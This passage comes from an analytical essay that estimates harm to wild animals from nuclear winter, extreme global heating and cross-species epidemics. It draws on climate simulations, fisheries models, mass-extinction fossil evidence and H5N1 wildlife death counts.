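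For the largest war, Gruber (2022), an editor of the journal that published the work by Harrison and colleagues, reports that plankton growth falls by more than 50% across the ocean and collapses completely in some regions. Cold surface water sinks, and the mixing that follows brings up nutrients but carries plankton down into the dark. The effect on growth depends on whether light or nutrients were scarcer before the war. In the northern Atlantic, light was scarcer, and growth stayed low for up to six years. In the Sargasso Sea, a clear and nutrient-poor part of the Atlantic, growth had recovered by the second year, and summer blooms were then stronger than before the war for another five years. Animals there would briefly go short of food and then have plenty for several years.

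Harrison and colleagues also found that the ocean didn't return to its old state. They expect recovery to take decades at the surface and centuries in the deep ocean, and changes in Arctic sea ice to last for thousands of years, which they call a "Nuclear Little Ice Age". The National Academies are more cautious, finding no evidence in simulations of up to 150 Tg of runaway ice growth that would keep the Earth cool for decades or centuries. The two positions may be compatible, since thicker Arctic ice need not cool the whole planet. The difference still matters for the long-run term in the harm formula, because a food web altered for centuries could leave more missing animal-years than the winter itself.

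Harrison and colleagues analysed the same simulations as Coupe and colleagues, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. So far, researchers have used only this one family of models to study the ocean after a nuclear war.

### From plankton to fish

A few studies extend these simulations to fish. *Marine wild-capture fisheries after nuclear war* (2020) combined a climate model with a model of the world's fisheries to test whether the sea could feed people if harvests failed. Cold and dim light would slow the growth of fish stocks, at worst by as much as unmitigated climate change would. According to Rutgers' *Effective pre-war fisheries management could help in global food emergency*, the simulated global catch fell by up to 29% when fishing continued as usual. When hungry people fished more intensively, the catch rose by about 30% for a year or two.

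These figures are for catches, which can fall because there are fewer fish or because people fish less. The total weight of fish is a better guide to what happens to the animals. North Carolina Sea Grant's *How would a nuclear war affect our climate and oceans* estimates that this weight would fall by about 20% over the ten years after a war between the United States and Russia.

The fall in fish (20%) may be smaller than the fall in plankton (more than half) partly because fish are cold-blooded, so they need less food in colder water. The number of animals that a food supply can support is the supply divided by what each animal needs. Suppose that food halves, and that the cold reduces each fish's needs by 30% but raises each seal's by 20%, because seals have to burn more energy to stay warm. (The 30% and 20% are invented.) The sea could then support 71% as many fish as before (0.5 ÷ 0.7),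 but only 42% as many seals (0.5 ÷ 1.2). If this is right, the fish results are probably too optimistic a guide to mammals and birds.

The same calculation is valid only if animals can spread their food evenly over the year, which they can't. A small bird that finds nothing to eat for a week dies, even if the year's total would have been enough. Annual figures for plant growth therefore tend to understate deaths, especially where food disappears for a season.

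The fisheries studies also assume that people survive and keep fishing, and none of the simulations covers human extinction. If humans died out, fishing would stop, and some stocks might shrink less than the models predict or even grow. Before dying out, though, hungry survivors would probably catch and hunt whatever they could.

### Which animals might survive

On land, the committee isn't sure that plant growth would fall everywhere. Forests in cold regions would lose part of an already short growing season. But plants in grasslands and deserts usually run out of water before they run out of warmth. Cooling reduces rainfall, but it also slows evaporation, and the National Academies think soils in dry regions would probably end up wetter. A study of 296 places on the Great Plains of the United States found that, with the same rainfall, grass grows better in cooler places.

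That is encouraging for antelope and grasshoppers, but the comparison is limited because the cooler places on the Great Plains still get full sunlight and their plants have had thousands of years to adapt. Large soot injections would bring sudden freezing and darkness, which would presumably eliminate the benefit.

Many animals can also survive a short cold spell. Insects and other small creatures do so as eggs or larvae, and large animals can walk or fly elsewhere and return later. In the early 2000s, a week of extreme cold in New Mexico, down to −31 °C, had no effect on which plants grew there or how abundant they were.

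The committee therefore regards the duration of the cold as the important variable. A week at −31 °C may do less harm than several years without a proper summer. Nobody knows how long stocks of seeds and dormant eggs would last, but if, for example, a third of the eggs in a pond's mud died each year and no adults laid new ones, 67% would be left after one year, 13% after five and less than 2% after ten. A few per cent may be enough for the species to survive, even though nearly all the individuals have died.

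Animals in the tropics would face less cooling than those farther north. With 5 Tg of soot, tropical land cools by only 0.5 to 1.5 °C. But many tropical animals never encounter frost and have no way to get through a winter, so in a larger war the smaller drop in temperature might still kill them. Fires could add to the damage. If farming failed in the north, hungry survivors might also clear tropical forest to grow food, while wild animals gained habitat in abandoned northern fields. The clearing would stop once humans died out.

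Deep-sea animals already live in the cold and the dark, and their surroundings would change slowly. The deep ocean is still cooling 25 years after a simulated 5 Tg war. But a plankton shortage would eventually reach these animals, because most of them eat dead matter that sinks from above.

Colder water takes up more carbon dioxide, which makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build skeletons and shells from aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate. The surface ocean first becomes slightly less acidic, which helps them, but the amount of dissolved aragonite then falls relative to what the water can hold. After injections of 27 Tg or more, it does not recover for at least 15 years, which is longer than the darkness lasts. In a 47 Tg simulation, the drop was large enough around the reefs of the Caribbean and the western Pacific that coral skeletons might start to dissolve.

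Nobody has modelled how nuclear winter would affect freshwater life. The committee had to use volcanoes and wildfires as stand-ins, and these suggest different outcomes. Fires can increase the nitrogen and phosphorus washing out of a landscape by 250 to 400 times, which feeds toxic algae. But five years after Mount St Helens erupted in 1980, the region's biodiversity showed little lasting change. Fish and insects could return there from undamaged rivers nearby, which might not exist after a nuclear war. Neither stand-in is much of a guide to what would happen in a lake that stays frozen through several summers.

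### How much soot would rise

All these results depend on the soot, and researchers disagree about it by a large factor. The mass that reaches the stratosphere is the product of five quantities:

$$M=A\times F\times b\times e\times s$$

Here *A* is the area that burns, *F* the fuel on each square metre, *b* the share of the fuel that burns, *e* the soot from each kilogram burnt, and *s* the share of the soot that rises high enough. If one study's value for each of these is half of another's, their estimates of the soot injected differ by a factor of 32.

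The best-known dispute concerns a war between India and Pakistan. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues had simulated an injection of about 5 Tg of soot. Jon Reisner's group at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubted this figure and simulated the fire street by street, along with its smoke. In their climate simulation, published in 2018, only about 0.8 Tg of soot entered the stratosphere. Blast can bury fuel under rubble, where it burns poorly, and most smoke from a weak fire stays low enough for rain to remove.

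Robock and colleagues replied in 2019 that the district in the fire simulation held too little fuel to produce a firestorm, unlike a crowded city centre. Reisner's group then ran the model with far more fuel and got a firestorm, with winds of nearly 180 metres per second, but still concluded that the effect on the climate would be small. Critics doubt whether the model can reproduce the firestorms of the Second World War.

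The wartime record supports each side in part. The smoke over Hamburg in July 1943 reached an estimated 9 to 12 km, which is close to the stratosphere at that latitude. Hiroshima also had a firestorm. The fire at Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area as Hiroshima's, perhaps because hills shielded some of the buildings and there was less to burn. Later simulations by other researchers suggest why the two groups' results differ so much. In these simulations, fires that lift smoke only 2 to 4 km have a negligible effect on the climate, and the effect grows as more intense fires put more smoke into the upper air. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on how much fuel a modern city contains and how completely it would burn, which nobody has measured well.

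The Australian wildfires provide a rough check on *s*. The National Academies estimate that about 28% of the smoke reached the stratosphere, give or take 27 percentage points. Only about 2.5% of that smoke was black carbon, the dark soot that absorbs sunlight. Smoke from a city would probably contain more black carbon and therefore rise higher. Many nuclear winter simulations assume pure black carbon, which may make the soot rise too far and last too long. But leaving out the paler organic particles can also make the simulated sky too bright. Adding 15 Tg of them to 5 Tg of soot increased the loss of sunlight in the first year by about 20% in one study and about 75% in another.

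The size of the war is uncertain as well. Much of the early research assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than now exist. The largest of the committee's four suggested scenarios has 2,000 warheads, and the committee considers the use of about half an arsenal more likely than the use of all of it.

Depending on which group is right, the harm to animals could be almost anything from none to catastrophic. By the rule of thumb above, 0.8 Tg of soot would cool the world by about 0.2 °C, less than Pinatubo did, and would kill few animals. If larger wars also produced much less soot than Robock's group expects, the nuclear route to human extinction would harm animals mainly through whatever killed the people who survived the war. But Reisner's group simulated a regional war with fairly small weapons, and their result may not apply to hundreds of larger explosions in Russian and American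 cities.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two newer studies use models that had played little part in the debate. One of them, *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, December 2025), reports simulations of 12 to 24 Tg of soot with a Canadian climate model. More than two-thirds of the soot was gone within a year, compared with less than a third in earlier studies. Cooling averaged over years six to fifteen was mild, at 0.2 °C for 12 Tg and 0.6 °C for 24 Tg.

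In the 12 Tg case, the world cooled rapidly in January and February but was about 0.4 °C warmer than normal in the first summer, because soot that was still fairly low in the atmosphere absorbed sunlight and radiated heat downwards. In the 20 Tg case, parts of Tibet warmed by 3–5 °C and western North America by 2–3 °C that summer, while rainfall stayed below normal. Cheung and colleagues suggest that this could raise the risk of wildfires. Animals in those regions might then experience cold, heat and fire within a year.

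The other study supports the older picture. Researchers at the University of Exeter used a British model to simulate a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia, with 5 Tg of soot. The abstract of *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* reports that the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year, and parts of Russia by 5 °C. Rainfall over mid-latitude farmland fell by about 40%. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* (2026) says the disruption would last about six years and around 40% of the long-lived radioactive material would fall in the Southern Hemisphere.

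The height of the soot probably explains much of why 5 Tg in one model cools the Earth more than 12 Tg in another. The Exeter team released their soot into the stratosphere. Cheung and colleagues released theirs a little lower, and only about 2 Tg of the 12 Tg, and about 5 Tg of the 24 Tg, reached the upper layer where soot lasts for years. Their largest war is therefore closer to the Exeter war than the total amounts of soot suggest, and soot injections from different papers are comparable only if the soot starts at about the same height.

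The Canadian model represents the stratosphere coarsely and doesn't simulate soot particles clumping together. It also became unstable above about 40 Tg, so it can't be used to check the 150 Tg results. The team ran the 12 Tg case only three times. Still, the study shows that the estimated length of the winter, which matters greatly for animals, depends heavily on the choice of model. A United Nations scientific panel is due to publish its own assessment of the effects of nuclear war by September 2027.

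### The 1983 warning and the missing animals

*Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (Ehrlich et al., 1983), the first biological assessment of nuclear winter, drew on far less evidence than is available now. It considered a large war at a time when arsenals were several times bigger than today's. Most of its physical predictions have held up, provided that enough soot rises.

| Expectation in 1983 | Simulations since |
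|---|---|
| Frost and low light for many months | Supported for large injections, and the darkness lasts for years |
| Effects might reach the Southern Hemisphere | Supported, since soot spreads almost evenly within two to three years |
| Severely restricted plant growth for a year or more | Supported for much of the ocean, mixed on land |
| High doses of ultraviolet light | Supported, but mostly after the soot has thinned |
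| Extinction of a large fraction of species "seems possible" | Nobody has simulated it |

The last of these matters most for animals, but it is also the least certain. The National Academies call the effects on biodiversity "highly uncertain" and mention local extinctions, from which a species can recover if it survives elsewhere. They found just one study of how a nuclear war might change biodiversity, and it covered two types of phytoplankton.

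Climate models were built to study slow warming, and those that include living things mostly include plants and plankton. Some include zooplankton, the tiny drifting animals that eat algae. *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions* simulated dust from an asteroid impact, and zooplankton fell by about 13% when plant growth in the sea fell by 25%. No comparable simulation covers birds, mammals, reptiles or insects after a nuclear war. The committee has asked for models that can simulate sudden cooling and the deaths it would cause.

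Until such models exist, the simulations can only estimate the loss of food and warmth, and the fraction of each group that a nuclear winter would kill has to be guessed from that. A rough guess for seals in the eastern Pacific after 150 Tg of soot might start from a halving of their food. For deer in Siberia, there is no agreed figure for the loss of plants. For species extinctions, the closest thing to a test is the fossil record of earlier periods of darkness and cold.

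## The fossil record of darkness, cold and heat

Fossils show which kinds of animal died out in past catastrophes and which survived. The closest match for nuclear winter is the asteroid impact that darkened the sky 66 million years ago, and the closest for extreme heating is the warming at the end of the Permian period, 252 million years ago.

### The asteroid and its soot

The asteroid that hit what is now Mexico at the end of the Cretaceous period was about 10 km across. About three-quarters of species disappeared, including all dinosaurs except birds. In *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (2016) attribute most of this loss to soot. They think the impact burned oil in the rock and threw the smoke into the stratosphere. From traces of burning in sediments, they made three estimates of the amount of soot and ran each through a climate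 model.

| Soot thrown up | Sunlight lost | Cooling on land | Years of strongest cooling | Predicted survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Tg | 50–60% | 6–9 °C | 2 | Crocodilians, and dinosaurs in the tropics |
| 1,500 Tg | 80–85% | 10–16 °C | 3 | Crocodilians only |
| 2,600 Tg | 85–90% | 10–18 °C | 5 | Neither |

Crocodilians (crocodiles, alligators and their relatives) did survive, so Kaiho and colleagues settled on the middle estimate.

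Kaiho and Oshima (2017), in *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, estimate that only about 350 Tg of that soot remained in the stratosphere. The largest simulated nuclear war has 150 Tg, so the asteroid produced a little over twice as much lasting soot, rather than ten times as much. If the same share remained in the 500 Tg case, that case had about 117 Tg of lasting soot, which makes it the closest of the three to such a war. It is also the case in which even some dinosaurs survive.

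Comparing temperatures is less reassuring, because the asteroid's soot cools the whole planet by 8–10 °C in Kaiho and Oshima's model, about as much as the National Academies' curve gives for 150 Tg. The models evidently differ in how much cooling they produce from a given mass of soot, so the war could be anything from much milder than the asteroid winter to nearly as severe.

The amount of soot is uncertain too. An older estimate put the soot from wildfires after the impact at about 70,000 Tg. Kaiho and colleagues left this soot out of their climate model because smoke from forest fires mostly stays low in the atmosphere. But smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 reached the stratosphere. If much of the Cretaceous wildfire smoke did the same, a nuclear winter would be far less severe than the asteroid winter.

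Drought, rather than cold, may have been the main killer in the tropics. In the model, rainfall on land within 15 degrees of the Equator fell by 75% in the 500 Tg case and by over 90% in the two larger cases, for 1.5 to 3.5 years. Tropical plants withered, and animals that had escaped the worst cold lost their food. Tropical wildlife might face the same danger in a large nuclear winter.

### Which animals survived

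The clearest pattern in the fossils is that survival varied with what animals ate. Kaiho and colleagues cite a count of fossil vertebrates from eastern Montana in which only 12% of land-dwelling species survived, compared with 90% of those in fresh water. Land animals depended on growing plants, while those in rivers depended more on dead leaves and other debris, which remained available after plants stopped growing. Similarly, about 90% of sea-floor species of foraminifera (single-celled organisms with shells) survived, while most species that drifted near the surface died out.

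Animals that could live on seeds may have had the same advantage on land. *Infernogallus*, a bird-like dinosaur of about 12 kg, died out even though it was small and ate plants, like some of the birds that survived. According to *Fruit-eating adaptations in a Late Cretaceous oviraptorosaur (Theropoda)*, it seems to have eaten mostly the flesh of fruit, which rots within weeks, while the seeds inside last for years.

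Body size also affected survival. *A new notosuchian crocodyliform from the Early Palaeocene of Patagonia* repeats an estimate that no land animal heavier than about 5–10 kg survived. A similar cut-off today would eliminate wolves, deer, sheep and all the great apes. But the same paper describes an exception, a lineage of large crocodile relatives that hunted on land and lived through the extinction. In the sea, the extinction hit the larger members of one major group of sharks hardest, according to *Tooth morphology elucidates shark evolution across the end-Cretaceous mass extinction*, but other large sharks soon took over as top predators.

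Large animals probably did badly because each one needs more food, so fewer of them can live in any place that stays habitable. Kaiho, Oshima and Ando estimate in *Selective survival at the Cretaceous–Paleogene boundary driven by infrared radiation* that even small predatory dinosaurs needed about ten times as much food as birds. By their estimate, a refuge might have held 200 to 1,000 dinosaurs but 30,000 to 200,000 birds. A population of a few hundred can easily die out by chance. Birds could also fly in search of a refuge.

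Many survivors, including small mammals, probably sheltered in burrows, though perhaps not from the cold. Debris from the impact heated the air as it fell back to Earth. CP24's *Dust cloud turned asteroid strike into global extinction, researchers say* (2026) describes a Purdue University study in which a layer of fine dust trapped this heat near the ground, killing animals that could not get underground or underwater. A nuclear war would burn cities but would not heat the whole planet's surface like this. If the heat did much of the killing on land, darkness and cold alone would do less harm there than the asteroid did.

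Kaiho and colleagues doubt that the heat caused most of the extinctions. It lasted minutes to hours, and they think enough animals would have survived in open country for most species to recover if years of cold had not followed. The losses at sea support their view, since water would have protected animals from the heat but not from a shortage of plankton. In *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns*, Ying, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) reproduced most of the losses among plankton with a model of darkness and body size.

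Researchers still disagree about what killed animals at the end of the Cretaceous. *Using an Earth System Model to Evaluate Kill Mechanisms*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes the exact causes of death as "speculative" and lists heat, acid, darkness, cold and ultraviolet light as candidates. A researcher quoted in Smithsonian Magazine thought it bold to name soot as the most effective of the climate factors. According to the magazine, the Cretaceous world was warm, which may have left its animals especially vulnerable to frost. Many of today's species come from lineages that lived through ice ages, so they might cope better with cold.

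### How long recovery took

In the models, temperature and rainfall were close to normal after about ten years. In *Fossil Worm Burrows Reveal Very Early Terrestrial Animal Activity*, Chin, Pearson and Ekdale (2013) reported dense networks of burrows in North Dakota that worms or similar animals dug less than 10,000 years after the impact. But carbon in ancient soils suggests that conditions on land stayed unsettled for about 1.5 million years, according to *Longer-term terrestrial responses in the aftermath of the end-Cretaceous mass extinction*.

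Some groups of animals recovered their diversity much faster than others. Palaeontologists know of 113 mammal species from the last stage of the Cretaceous and 428 from the next stage, which lasted more than four million years. Between the same two stages, the number of known bird species fell from 30 to five, and that of crocodiles and their relatives fell from 44 to 21.

None of these times says how quickly the number of living animals recovered. New species take hundreds of thousands of years or more to evolve, but surviving ones can multiply as soon as they have food. A population reduced to a thousandth of its size and growing by 10% a year would be back to normal in about 72 years:

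$$t=\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 1.1}\approx 72.$$

This kind of recovery affects the number of missing animal-years more than the return of lost variety does, if the survivors can fill the habitat of the species that died out.

### Kaiho's forecast

Kaiho (2022), in *Extinction magnitude of animals in the near future*, used past extinctions to estimate how many species will die out by 2500, with and without a nuclear war. The paper considers four causes of extinction:

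- a change in the global temperature;
- pollution, for which the amount of mercury in sediments is a stand-in;
- deforestation, as a share of the original forest;
- soot in the stratosphere.

For each cause, Kaiho plotted the size of past changes against the share of species lost and drew a curve. Kaiho then estimated how large each change would be in future and read the loss off the curve. The first three curves use the end-Permian extinction, two earlier or smaller crises and the extinctions of recent centuries. For example, people have cleared less than 40% of the original forest, and about 1% of species have died out. The loss of all forest at the end of the Permian coincided with the loss of 80% of species in the sea and 97% on land.

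The soot curve gives the most direct estimate for a nuclear winter. Soot alone would eliminate 10–20% of animal species after a minor nuclear war, such as one between India and Pakistan, and 40–50% after a major one between the United States and Russia. The figure for the asteroid is about 70%.

Kaiho then combined the causes in two scenarios. In the "most likely" one, greenhouse gas emissions start to fall between 2060 and 2080, and the world is 3.0 °C warmer in 2100 than in the late nineteenth century. In the "worst" one, emissions, pollution and deforestation keep rising until about the end of the century or later. The table gives the percentage of species lost, with ranges that cover two assumptions about how deadly warming is and two ways of weighting the causes.

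| | Sea, most likely | Land vertebrates, most likely | Sea, worst | Land vertebrates, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war | 3–13 | 15–21 | 9–30 | 31–41 |
| Minor war | 8–15 | 22–28 | 15–33 | 38–47 |
| Major war | 26–28 | 29–36 | 34–55 | 46–54 |

In the most likely scenario, 12–14% of species go extinct without a war and 28–31% with a major one, averaged over land and sea. In the worst scenario, the averages are 23–33% without a war and 43–51% with a major one.

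### Testing the method

In the most likely scenario, a major war combined with warming, pollution and deforestation eliminates fewer species (28–31%) than the war's soot would alone (40–50%). This can't be an accurate description of events, because adding three more causes of death can't reduce the number of species lost. The combined figure is lower because Kaiho took a weighted average of the four losses. With equal weights, a war that alone would eliminate 48% of species adds only 12 percentage points to the total.

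To avoid the problem, we can combine the causes in the same way as the tolls of two routes. If soot eliminated 45% of species and everything else eliminated 15% of the rest, the total would be 53%.

The combined figures also depend on humans surviving. Kaiho estimated future deforestation from the size of the human population, and future pollution from carbon dioxide emissions. If humans died out, deforestation and pollution would fall almost immediately, and forests would begin to grow back over abandoned fields. Existing warming would persist, but most of the expected further warming would not occur. The figures for soot alone are therefore more useful for a human extinction.

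Those figures rest on a single past event, the asteroid impact, which isn't enough to determine how species loss varies with the amount of soot. If the loss rose in direct proportion to the soot, 150 Tg would eliminate about 30% of species (70% × 150 ÷ 350), not 40–50%. If most species could withstand the cold up to some threshold, the loss might be smaller still. Five years earlier, Kaiho and Oshima had classed everything between 59 and 230 Tg as "no mass extinction". The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, since the later one uses "major mass extinction" only for losses above 60%, but they give very different impressions of the same amount of soot.

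The curve's one data point is partly circular, because Kaiho and colleagues chose among their soot estimates by checking which one best matched the animals that died out. And if heat, acid or dust from the asteroid impact caused some of those extinctions, the curve wrongly attributes them to soot. On the other hand, 28% of assessed species are already threatened, which may make modern animals easier to drive extinct than Cretaceous ones. A loss of 40–50% is reasonable to try in a calculation, but the evidence does not rule out 10% or 60%.

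### Two ancient warmings

Extreme heating is the form of deliberate ecosystem disruption with the best fossil parallel. At the end of the Permian, huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia released carbon dioxide, and the tropical sea surface warmed by about 10 °C in roughly 60,000 years. The end-Permian mass extinction was the largest of the past 500 million years. *Future diversity and lifespan of metazoans under global warming and oxygen depletion* (Kaiho, 2026) compiles figures that allow a comparison with the asteroid extinction. They count families, which are groups of related species, so the extinction percentages are lower than for species.

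| Families lost | End-Permian warming | Asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Insects | 35% | 8% |
| Land vertebrates | 54% | 38% |
| Sea animals | 50% | 15% |

The warming was worse for all three groups. The gap was widest for sea animals and for insects, which make up a large share of land animals.

About 56 million years ago, the Earth warmed by roughly 6 °C without a mass extinction. Kaiho estimates that under 10% of species were lost, and suggests this was because forests survived and no particles blocked the sunlight. In the end-Permian crisis, by contrast, heat was combined with the loss of forests, poisoning and a shortage of oxygen in the sea. Most kinds of animal may therefore be able to survive 6 °C of warming alone. But people could survive it too, so warming intended to kill everyone would have to be much more severe and would probably destroy forests as well.

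*Maximum rates of climate change are systematically underestimated in the geological record* (Kemp, Eichenseer and Kiessling, 2015) puts the duration of the later warming at 5,000 to 20,000 years. Its average pace was therefore about two to seven times that of the end-Permian warming, yet it did far less harm, so speed doesn't explain the difference between the two events in any simple way.

### Is there a threshold?

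Song, Kemp and colleagues (2021), in *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions*, divided most of the past 450 million years into 45 intervals and compared the largest temperature change in each with the extinction rate of sea animals. The five biggest mass extinctions all came with temperature changes of at least about 5.2 °C, at rates above 10 °C per million years. When they left out these five, the link between temperature change and extinction was weaker but remained. Extinction also rose more steeply with warming than with cooling.

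The warming of 56 million years ago may not fit the rule. It easily exceeded the threshold for speed, and estimates of how much the sea surface warmed run from 4–5 °C to about 6 °C. If the higher figure is right, the warming passed both thresholds without causing a mass extinction. The rule would then describe what mass extinctions have in common but would not reliably predict them.

It's also hard to separate hot extinctions from cold ones. Song and colleagues associate the end-Ordovician extinction, about 443 million years ago, with a cooling of 8.4 °C, while Kaiho uses it as an example of warming. The planet may have both cooled and warmed. *Role of volcanism and impact heating in mass extinction climate shifts* explains that volcanic heat can release sulphur dioxide, which cools the planet, or carbon dioxide, which warms it, depending on how hot the rock becomes. Another Kaiho paper,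 *Relationship between extinction magnitude and climate change* (2022), found that the size of the temperature change predicted the loss of species about equally well for warming and cooling.

Land warms more than the sea. Tohoku University's *The bigger the temperature change, the larger the extinction event* (2022), a summary of that paper, gives a ratio of 2.2 to 1. Land vertebrates therefore die out at a lower level of global warming than sea animals, even though they tolerate a larger change in local temperature.

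### How much heat animals can bear

Mammals constantly produce heat and have to get rid of it. When the air is hotter than their bodies, they can lose heat only by evaporating water, through sweating or panting, and this stops working in very humid air. In theory, the most people can survive for several hours is about 35 °C, measured with a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Other mammals have similar body temperatures, so their limits are probably close to ours. Small mammals can shelter underground until night, but large ones such as cows and elephants can't.

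Most cold-blooded land animals outside the polar regions have an upper heat limit of 45–47 °C. In the model by Kaiho (2026), no animal survives on the land surface where the average daily high in the hottest month exceeds 46 °C. All land within 30 degrees of the Equator passes that limit when the global average temperature reaches 37 °C, which is 23 °C above today's. Deep-sea animals last until about 47 °C. These limits are for the most heat-tolerant animals, and many species would die out much earlier because they tolerate less heat or because the plants they eat have died.

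### Why centuries of heat may be worse than ten dark years

Most of the ways in which animals survived the asteroid depend on waiting. A seed or a dormant egg can last ten years but rarely 500, and a food chain based on dead leaves runs down if no new leaves grow. Burrows also protect against a hot day or a cold winter much better than against a hotter climate. In *t* years, warmth spreads down through soil to a depth of roughly

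$$d\approx\sqrt{\kappa t},$$

where *κ* is about 25 square metres per year. That is 5 metres in one year and 50 metres in a century. An animal living 2.5 metres down would escape the hottest afternoons, but its burrow would soon be as warm as the new yearly average.

The deep sea would also lose much of its protection. Warm water holds less oxygen, but animals need more oxygen in it, and warming weakens the currents that carry oxygen down from the surface. Song and colleagues note that heat and lack of oxygen are especially deadly together. Centuries of heat would be long enough to change the deep water. The darkness after the asteroid was too short to change it much, which helps explain why so many bottom-dwelling species survived.

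One advantage of a long catastrophe is that animals have time to move towards the poles or adapt, but only if the heat also comes on slowly. Industrial gases, however, could warm the planet within decades and keep it hot for centuries. Small animals would probably still do best. Some relatives of mammals became smaller during the end-Permian extinction, according to *Body Size Reductions in Nonmammalian Eutheriodont Therapsids*, and *Cephalopod body size and macroecology through deep time* reports that smaller ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, suffered less in all the big extinctions.

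### Species, individuals and speed

Palaeontologists count a species as a survivor even if 99.9% of its members died, as long as the rest multiplied again. The 90% of freshwater species that survived the asteroid may have lost almost all their members or relatively few. In the harm formula, the fraction killed is 1 for an extinct species but can be almost anything below 1 for a surviving one, so the 40–50% figure for a major war is not an estimate of the share of animals killed.

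Even the species count is incomplete. Birds survived the asteroid, yet the preprint by Kaiho and colleagues lists fossils from both sides of the boundary for no bird species and only 7.1% of mammal species. Bird bones are fragile and seldom fossilise. The stages before and after the impact also lasted millions of years, so many of the missing species must have died out at other times.

For heat, the larger problem is speed. On average, the end-Permian sea warmed about 42 times more slowly than the sea has warmed in recent decades. A deliberate heating of 10 °C in a century would be almost 600 times faster than that ancient average. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because an average over 60,000 years hides shorter bursts. Kemp and colleagues compiled 194 past temperature changes and found that the size of a change grows only slowly with the time over which one measures it, roughly as time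 to the power 0.1. If that held at the end of the Permian, a 10 °C warming over 60,000 years could have included a burst of about 5 °C in a single century:

$$10\times\left(\frac{100}{60{,}000}\right)^{0.1}\approx 5.$$

Deliberately heating the planet by 10 °C in a century would still cause about twice as much warming as that burst. The greenhouse gases would last for centuries, so animals would have no cooler intervals in which they might recover.

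## Observed epidemics that crossed between species

A disease kills only the animals it can infect and leaves food and shelter for the others, whereas darkness and heat threaten almost every animal in the places they reach. Biologists have followed several diseases that spread through many kinds of animal, and these are the best evidence of how much collateral harm a cross-species pathogen might do.

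### Why a pathogen infects some species and not others

To spread in a species, a pathogen has to enter an animal's body, multiply despite the immune system, and leave the body to infect the next animal. A virus enters a cell by attaching to a particular molecule on the cell's surface, called a receptor, and then uses the cell's machinery to copy itself. Receptors and cell machinery differ between species, and so does body temperature. The chytrid fungus that kills frogs stops growing at about 28 °C, so mammals and birds are too warm for it.

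Related species have inherited similar receptors, cells and immune defences from a common ancestor, so they tend to catch the same diseases. *Host Phylogeny Constrains Cross-Species Emergence and Establishment of Rabies Virus in Bats* (Streicker et al., 2010) compared rabies viruses from 23 species of North American bat and found that the virus had jumped more often between close relatives than between distant ones.

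The COVID-19 virus allows a similar comparison, starting from humans. In *Broad host range of SARS-CoV-2 predicted by comparative and structural analysis of ACE2 in vertebrates* (2020), Damas and colleagues compared the human receptor for the virus with the same molecule in 410 vertebrates and sorted the species into five classes of risk. Only apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia were in the highest class, and no birds, reptiles, amphibians or fish were in the top three.

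A disease lethal to people would threaten apes and monkeys first, then other mammals. It might infect some birds, but would rarely reach fish or insects. Most animals are insects or other invertebrates, so a disease confined to mammals would spare nearly all animals even if it killed every mammal.

Kinship is only a rough guide, however. Damas and colleagues rated the weasel family as unlikely hosts, but mink, which belong to that family, catch COVID-19 very easily. Even close relatives can fare differently. Ashley, Vanstreels and colleagues report in *High pathogenicity avian influenza in pinniped conservation* that grey seals in the North Atlantic carry several mild strains of bird flu with no visible illness, while harbour seals in the same waters repeatedly die of such strains. Grey seals' unusually varied immune genes may be part of the reason.

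The severity of a disease in people also does not predict its severity in other species. In 2013, rhinovirus C, which usually gives people a cold, killed five of the 56 chimpanzees in a Ugandan community. Conversely, a virus deadly to people could be harmless to most of the animals it infects.

### Bird flu since 2020

H5N1 bird flu has spread through more species than any other well-documented recent epidemic among birds and mammals. Today's viruses descend from one that infected farmed geese in southern China in 1996. They began to spread much more widely in 2020, reaching South America in October 2022 and Antarctica by January 2024. Wildlife Health Australia's *Alert* reports that the virus was first detected in Australia in June 2026 and in New Zealand a month later, so it has now reached every continent.

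By December 2025, the avian influenza virus had infected 598 species of bird and 102 species of mammal, up from 485 and 48 in August 2024, according to a United Nations count reported by the environmental news site Mongabay. More testing probably accounts for some of the increase, but the virus has also kept reaching new places and hosts. FAO's *Global Avian Influenza Viruses with Zoonotic Potential situation update* (2026) listed a dolphin, a red fox and two kinds of seal among recent cases in Australia in its October edition.

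The December count amounts to roughly 5% of the world's 11,000 or so bird species and under 2% of its 6,500 or so mammal species. These are minimums, because nobody has tested most species. A species counts as infected after a single confirmed case, whether one fox caught the virus from a dead gull or thousands of sea lions infected each other.

H5N1 infects both birds and mammals, whose lineages split more than 300 million years ago, so it is an exception to the rule that diseases stay among related species. Seals help show how it could cross. Harbour seals have the type of receptor that bird flu viruses use in their upper airways, and many receptors of the type that mammalian flu viruses use in their lungs. Seals also share beaches with infected seabirds. Genetic evidence increasingly suggests that the virus then passed directly between seals and sea lions in South America. It acquired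 several mutations that helped it infect mammals, but it could still kill birds.

Infected seals have tremors, seizures and difficulty breathing, and generally die within a few days of the first signs. A large animal would take much longer to starve in a nuclear winter. But death from the infection may still be very painful, so its duration alone doesn't determine how much weight to give it.

### Deaths counted and deaths estimated

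Ashley and colleagues put the minimum toll in South America at 1,000 fur seals, 17,400 southern elephant seals and 36,000 sea lions. The elephant seal figure is an estimate that covers only pups that died in Argentina in 2023, and it is not known how many adults died with them.

Other figures for the same virus come from different kinds of evidence. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) reports recorded crane deaths in Germany, while the Australian Antarctic Program estimated deaths on Heard Island from drone surveys.

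| Animals | Number | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| South American sea lions | At least 36,000 | Minimum number of deaths |
| Elephant seal pups, Argentina, 2023 | 17,400 | Estimated deaths |
| Elephant seal pups, Heard Island, 2025 | 13,000 of 17,000 | Estimated deaths |
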